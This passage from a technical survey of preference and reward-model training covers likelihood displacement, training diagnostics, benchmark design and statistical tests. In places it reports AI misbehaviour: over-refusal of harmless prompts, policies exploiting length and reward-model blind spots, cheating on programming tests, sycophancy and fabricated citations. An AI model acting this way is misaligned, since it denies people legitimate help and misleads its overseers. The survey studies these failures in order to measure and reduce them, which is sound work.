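| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability divides the probability by about 150,000. The two methods with the widest gaps also did the most damage to unrelated outputs, so choosing a method by its gap would have meant picking one of the worst. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as Gate-DPO without any gate. The evidence that these changes improve the generated text is weaker, since it comes from AI judges comparing answers to 30 prompts.

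Displacement also varied widely in severity. With ordinary DPO, the log-probability of preferred outputs on HH-RLHF fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. It therefore makes sense to measure displacement before adopting a remedy.

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues address the gradient imbalance instead. Their method, AdaDPO, increases the weight on the preferred output as it becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, up to double the usual weight. AdaDPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of 16 combinations of settings, and its best win rate was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO. DPO scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers leave open whether AdaDPO also reduces displacement.

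### Displacement in reinforcement learning

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers can also become less likely, or barely more likely, under GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked this training method in a model that answers questions with a search engine. For about the first 60 steps of one run, the probability of correct answers stayed flat while the reward rose. The probability then declined slowly until about step 120, while the reward kept rising. After that, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed.

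Part of the cause was that wrong answers often began with a good search, which GRPO penalised along with the mistake. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers found the same documents as a correct answer's. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an action becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised average scores on seven benchmarks by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain presumably comes from avoiding the collapse.

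### When displacement is harmless

A request for a condolence letter has many good answers. If training makes the preferred letter less likely and equally good letters more likely, the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues suggest that this often happens in general chat training, since DPO has improved many models despite displacement.

A small fall in the probability of the preferred outputs may even help. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found that win rates were often best when this probability was neither very high nor very low. Slightly lower probabilities were associated with more varied text, and higher ones with better recall of facts. Adding a supervised loss term made little difference to quality unless it changed the probability of the preferred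 outputs, and raising that probability too far could make the results worse.

Displacement matters more when the preferred output is valuable in itself, as with a verified solution, an expert's demonstration or an answer distilled from a stronger model. It matters most when the preferred output is a refusal and the likely alternatives are dangerous.

### What to log during training

As with KTO, a developer should record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected outputs separately, on both training and held-out pairs. Cho and colleagues also track the log of the sum of the two probabilities, which falls when probability moves to unjudged outputs. Mouiche and Bahi also track unrelated outputs and the model's most probable outputs. Shi and colleagues record the total probability and entropy of the ten most probable next tokens.

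| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | None visible |
| Both fall, rejected faster | Likelihood displacement |
| Both rise, preferred faster | The model is becoming more likely to produce the rejected output |
| Preferred and unrelated outputs fall, most probable output rises | Squeezing effect |
| Entropy of the top ten tokens rises, then starts to fall | The model has begun to favour tokens that do not belong in good answers |
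| Total probability of the top ten tokens falls | Text is becoming random and may switch languages |
| Answers grow much longer while win rate falls | Exploitation of length |
| In GRPO, correct answers become less likely while reward rises | Early stage of a possible collapse, more urgent if entropy and gradient size also climb |

In Shi and colleagues' runs with DPO and IPO, entropy and the win rate often began to fall at the same point, so they suggest using the fall in entropy as a signal to stop training early.

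Log-probabilities cannot distinguish benign displacement from catastrophic displacement, because they do not show what the model writes instead. A developer also has to sample answers at each checkpoint and measure the behaviour the training is meant to change. In the refusal experiment, the loss improved while the models became less safe, and counting refusals at each checkpoint would have revealed this.

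## Testing whether the failures improved the inferred preferences

Counting refusals or errors at each checkpoint shows whether a model improved, but not whether the failures in its training data caused the improvement. Adding failures to a dataset also adds text and training steps, either of which could help. To isolate the value of the failures, a developer has to train the same model on several versions of the data that differ only in the outputs and their labels.

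### Four training runs

Suppose a developer has two accepted and two rejected outputs for each of 5,000 prompts. Each run uses every prompt and 10,000 labels.

| Run | Outputs for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Accepted only | Two accepted |
| Rejected only | Two rejected |
| Both | One accepted, one rejected |
| Both, shuffled | One accepted, one rejected, with the labels swapped for a random half of the prompts |

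If training on both accepted and rejected outputs works better than training on accepted outputs only, replacing some successes with failures helped. If the two work equally well, failures are still useful when they are easier to collect. Rejected outputs contain usable information if training on them alone improves the original model. If it doesn't, the failures may be uninformative, or the model may succeed too rarely to benefit, as with the logic puzzles.

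If the run with shuffled labels does as well as the one with correct labels, the labels contributed nothing. This can happen, since even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B at mathematics.

PMPO can train a policy on all four datasets, but a reward model can't learn from accepted outputs alone, because a constant reward would fit them perfectly. The developer could instead pair each accepted output with an unlabelled one from the same policy, then check whether replacing the unlabelled outputs with known failures produces a better reward model.

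Requiring two outputs of each kind also limits which prompts can be used. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on a prompt, four samples will include exactly two failures only 5% of the time. The comparison is therefore most informative about prompts of medium difficulty, unless the developer samples many more outputs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes close to the shuffled comparison. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to the training data did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding checked pairs did, as did adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Correct labels mattered, but every pair contained both a preferred and a rejected output, so the experiments do not show how much the rejected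 outputs contributed.

### A three-point gain on 1,000 test pairs

Suppose a reward model trained without failures ranks 80% of 1,000 test pairs correctly, and one trained with failures ranks 83% correctly. If the two models had faced different sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1,000) = 0.0174.

The gain of 0.03 is inconclusive because it is only 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

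If both models ranked the same pairs, the developer can learn more by looking at where they disagree. Suppose only the new model is right on 70 pairs and only the old one on 40. They agree on the other 890, which give no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test asks whether a 70–40 split could easily arise if each disagreement were a coin toss:

(70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 8.2.

A value this high would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the same three-point gain is now clear evidence of a difference. The result depends heavily on how many pairs the models disagree on. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models with these accuracies would disagree on about 302 pairs, split 166 to 136, and the statistic would be only 3.0.

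*Confidently Wrong* (2026) used an exact version of this test to compare a specialised module with Claude Opus 4.7 on legal questions. Only the module was right on 34 questions, and only Claude was right on 13. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 0.3% of the time.

McNemar's test assumes that the test pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from groups of nine that shared a prompt, and all nine pairs in a group always had the same result, the true statistic would be 0.9 instead of 8.2. The test also compares only two particular trained models. Retraining with a different random seed could reverse the result, so a developer should repeat each training run several times before concluding that the failures helped.

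### Benchmarks with subtle failures

Test pairs are of little use if the rejected answer is obviously bad. *RM-Bench* (2024) therefore uses answers that differ subtly in content and varies their style separately. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of its about 1,330 prompts has three correct and three incorrect answers. Each set of three has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in the "hard" pairs, the styles match in the "normal" pairs, and the correct answer is more elaborate in the "easy" pairs.

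A reward model that ignored content and always favoured the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its 50% average would look like guessing, but the separate scores would reveal the bias. One older 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.9%, 71.9% and 42.1%, which is worse than chance on hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an attempt to remove such biases raised another model's hard score from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered its easy score from 87.6% to 82.0%, and the average rose by less than two points.

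*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct answer against three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each incorrect one would choose the correct answer only 73% of the time. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. For factual questions, the researchers told models to insert subtle errors into some of the answers. For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, a program checked which answers complied.

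The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 6 points, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the Ties score penalises it because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A reward model trained to widen every small gap, as in FA-IRL, might fail on Ties while doing well in the other domains.

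Recent models do well on both benchmarks. The best model in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, with 8 billion parameters, scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, including 93.5% on hard pairs. It scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, where its weakest domain was precise instructions, at 67.8%. A judge with 26 billion parameters in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, but it received both answers together, so its score is hard to compare with those of models that score answers separately.

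Rankings also depend on the benchmark. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a judge with 122 billion parameters scored lower than an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on RewardBench 2 (82.9% versus 84.1%) but higher on JudgeBench, a test of objective correctness (85.2% versus 80.0%).

### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Developers usually want a reward model to train a policy, but a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Accuracy predicts results better when the reward model only selects among finished outputs. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests. The quality of the chosen answers correlated with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 at 0.87.

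They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, provided they shared the policy's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The researchers recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

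Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weaker relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and treated another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Part of the explanation is that some ranking errors do no harm. An output whose reward is below the policy's average generally becomes less likely however far below it is, and an output the policy almost never writes has little influence. An error can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. In a simplified policy with a separate score for each answer, training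 raises an answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

| Reward given to the mediocre answer | Average reward | Push on the mediocre answer | Push on the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | −0.62 | +0.284 | +0.016 |
| −1 (wrong) | −0.98 | −0.004 | +0.020 |

With the correct reward, the policy first moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer as a failure, the policy moves towards the best answer instead. Shang and colleagues designed a measure that ignores mistakes when every rejected output scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement were also below 0.4.

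*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the most recent of these studies, trained policies to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories and a judge chose the better one for DPO. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered immediately. But according to a larger reference judge, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

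The reference judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have favoured the policies that similar judges had trained. When a different judge compared 80 sampled pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate judges' policies in 42, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, and the published margins of error do not cover variation between training runs.

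Length can cause similar problems. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while the answers of one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model stayed much more stable in length.

Benchmark accuracy helps developers discard poor reward models but not choose among good ones. To compare the remaining models, developers can briefly train a policy with each and have people, or a judge from another model family, compare the outputs. If the true reward is known, they can also use STARC to check the sizes of the scores.

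### Avoidance that has spread too far

Training against failures can teach a model to avoid acceptable outputs that resemble them. If its failures include instructions for breaking into houses, it may refuse to help someone locked out of their own house. Researchers call this over-refusal. To test for it, a developer can write harmless prompts that share words or topics with the rejected data, pair each with a harmful prompt, and measure how often the model refuses each kind before and after training.

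*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 openly available models. It used four prompt collections, including XSTest, which matches safe prompts with unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look dangerous. Two judge models labelled each of more than 7 million responses as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives some of the OR-Bench results.

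| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so a high refusal rate did not show that a model was safe. Some refusals seemed to be triggered by the topic alone. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might be discriminatory. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were unsafe. The study compares finished models, so it cannot show which training data caused the refusals.

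Many of these models are old, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six recent models rarely failed the classic over-refusal tests. Small test sets also give imprecise estimates. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 214 safe prompts from XSTest, and a model that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 1.4%. Prompts similar to the developer's own rejected data are therefore more useful.

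Labeling refusals takes care because a model can withhold help without saying no. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but leaves out the core information. It also found that models refused fewer harmless requests when the refusals in their training data gave a reason without a refusal statement. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that the usual tests are too narrow because they leave out requests to get around unjust or absurd rules.

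Training a model not to fabricate citations can also make it avoid real ones. Suppose 100 answers contain 60 real citations and 20 fabricated ones before training, and 15 real ones and 2 fabricated ones afterward. Fabrications have fallen by 90%, and the share of citations that are real has risen from 75% to 88%. But the model also gives 45 fewer real citations, which would not show up in a test that counted only fabrications.

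### Failure types missing from training

If a developer splits a dataset at random, the training and test sets will contain the same types of failure. A reward model can then score well by learning the signs of each type, such as the phrasing of invented citations, without learning why people reject them. To test for this, the developer can leave one type out of training, test the model on it, and repeat this for every type. Accuracy of 90% on familiar types and 85% on the omitted ones would suggest that the model had learned something general. If accuracy on the omitted types were 55%, the model would have learned little more than the signs of the familiar ones.

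AI judges can score much higher on a benchmark when their guidance is based on examples from it. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance for judges using 100 examples from each domain of a benchmark, then tested the judges on the remaining examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.3% to 86.8% on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain, and its safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%. Some of the safety gain may come from learning the benchmark's criteria for when a model should refuse. The guidance also helped in related domains, so the gain was not entirely specific to the examples.

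A reward model that scores well on one set of failures may still do poorly on others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that a better score on standard benchmarks did not guarantee less social bias. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on tasks in which a model operates a computer, which chat benchmarks do not cover. The best judge scored 89.7%, just under the 90% that the study calls a common threshold for use in training. Small open models scored up to twenty points lower.

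Failure types that the reward model misses matter especially in reinforcement learning, because the policy can exploit them. For example, testing Beigi and colleagues' detector only on sycophancy would not have shown that it missed cheating on programming tests.

Holding out a type of failure works only if the developer does not use it to make decisions. A developer who trains 20 reward models and keeps the one that does best on invented quotations has selected for performance on that type, and needs another unseen type to estimate how the chosen model will handle new failures.
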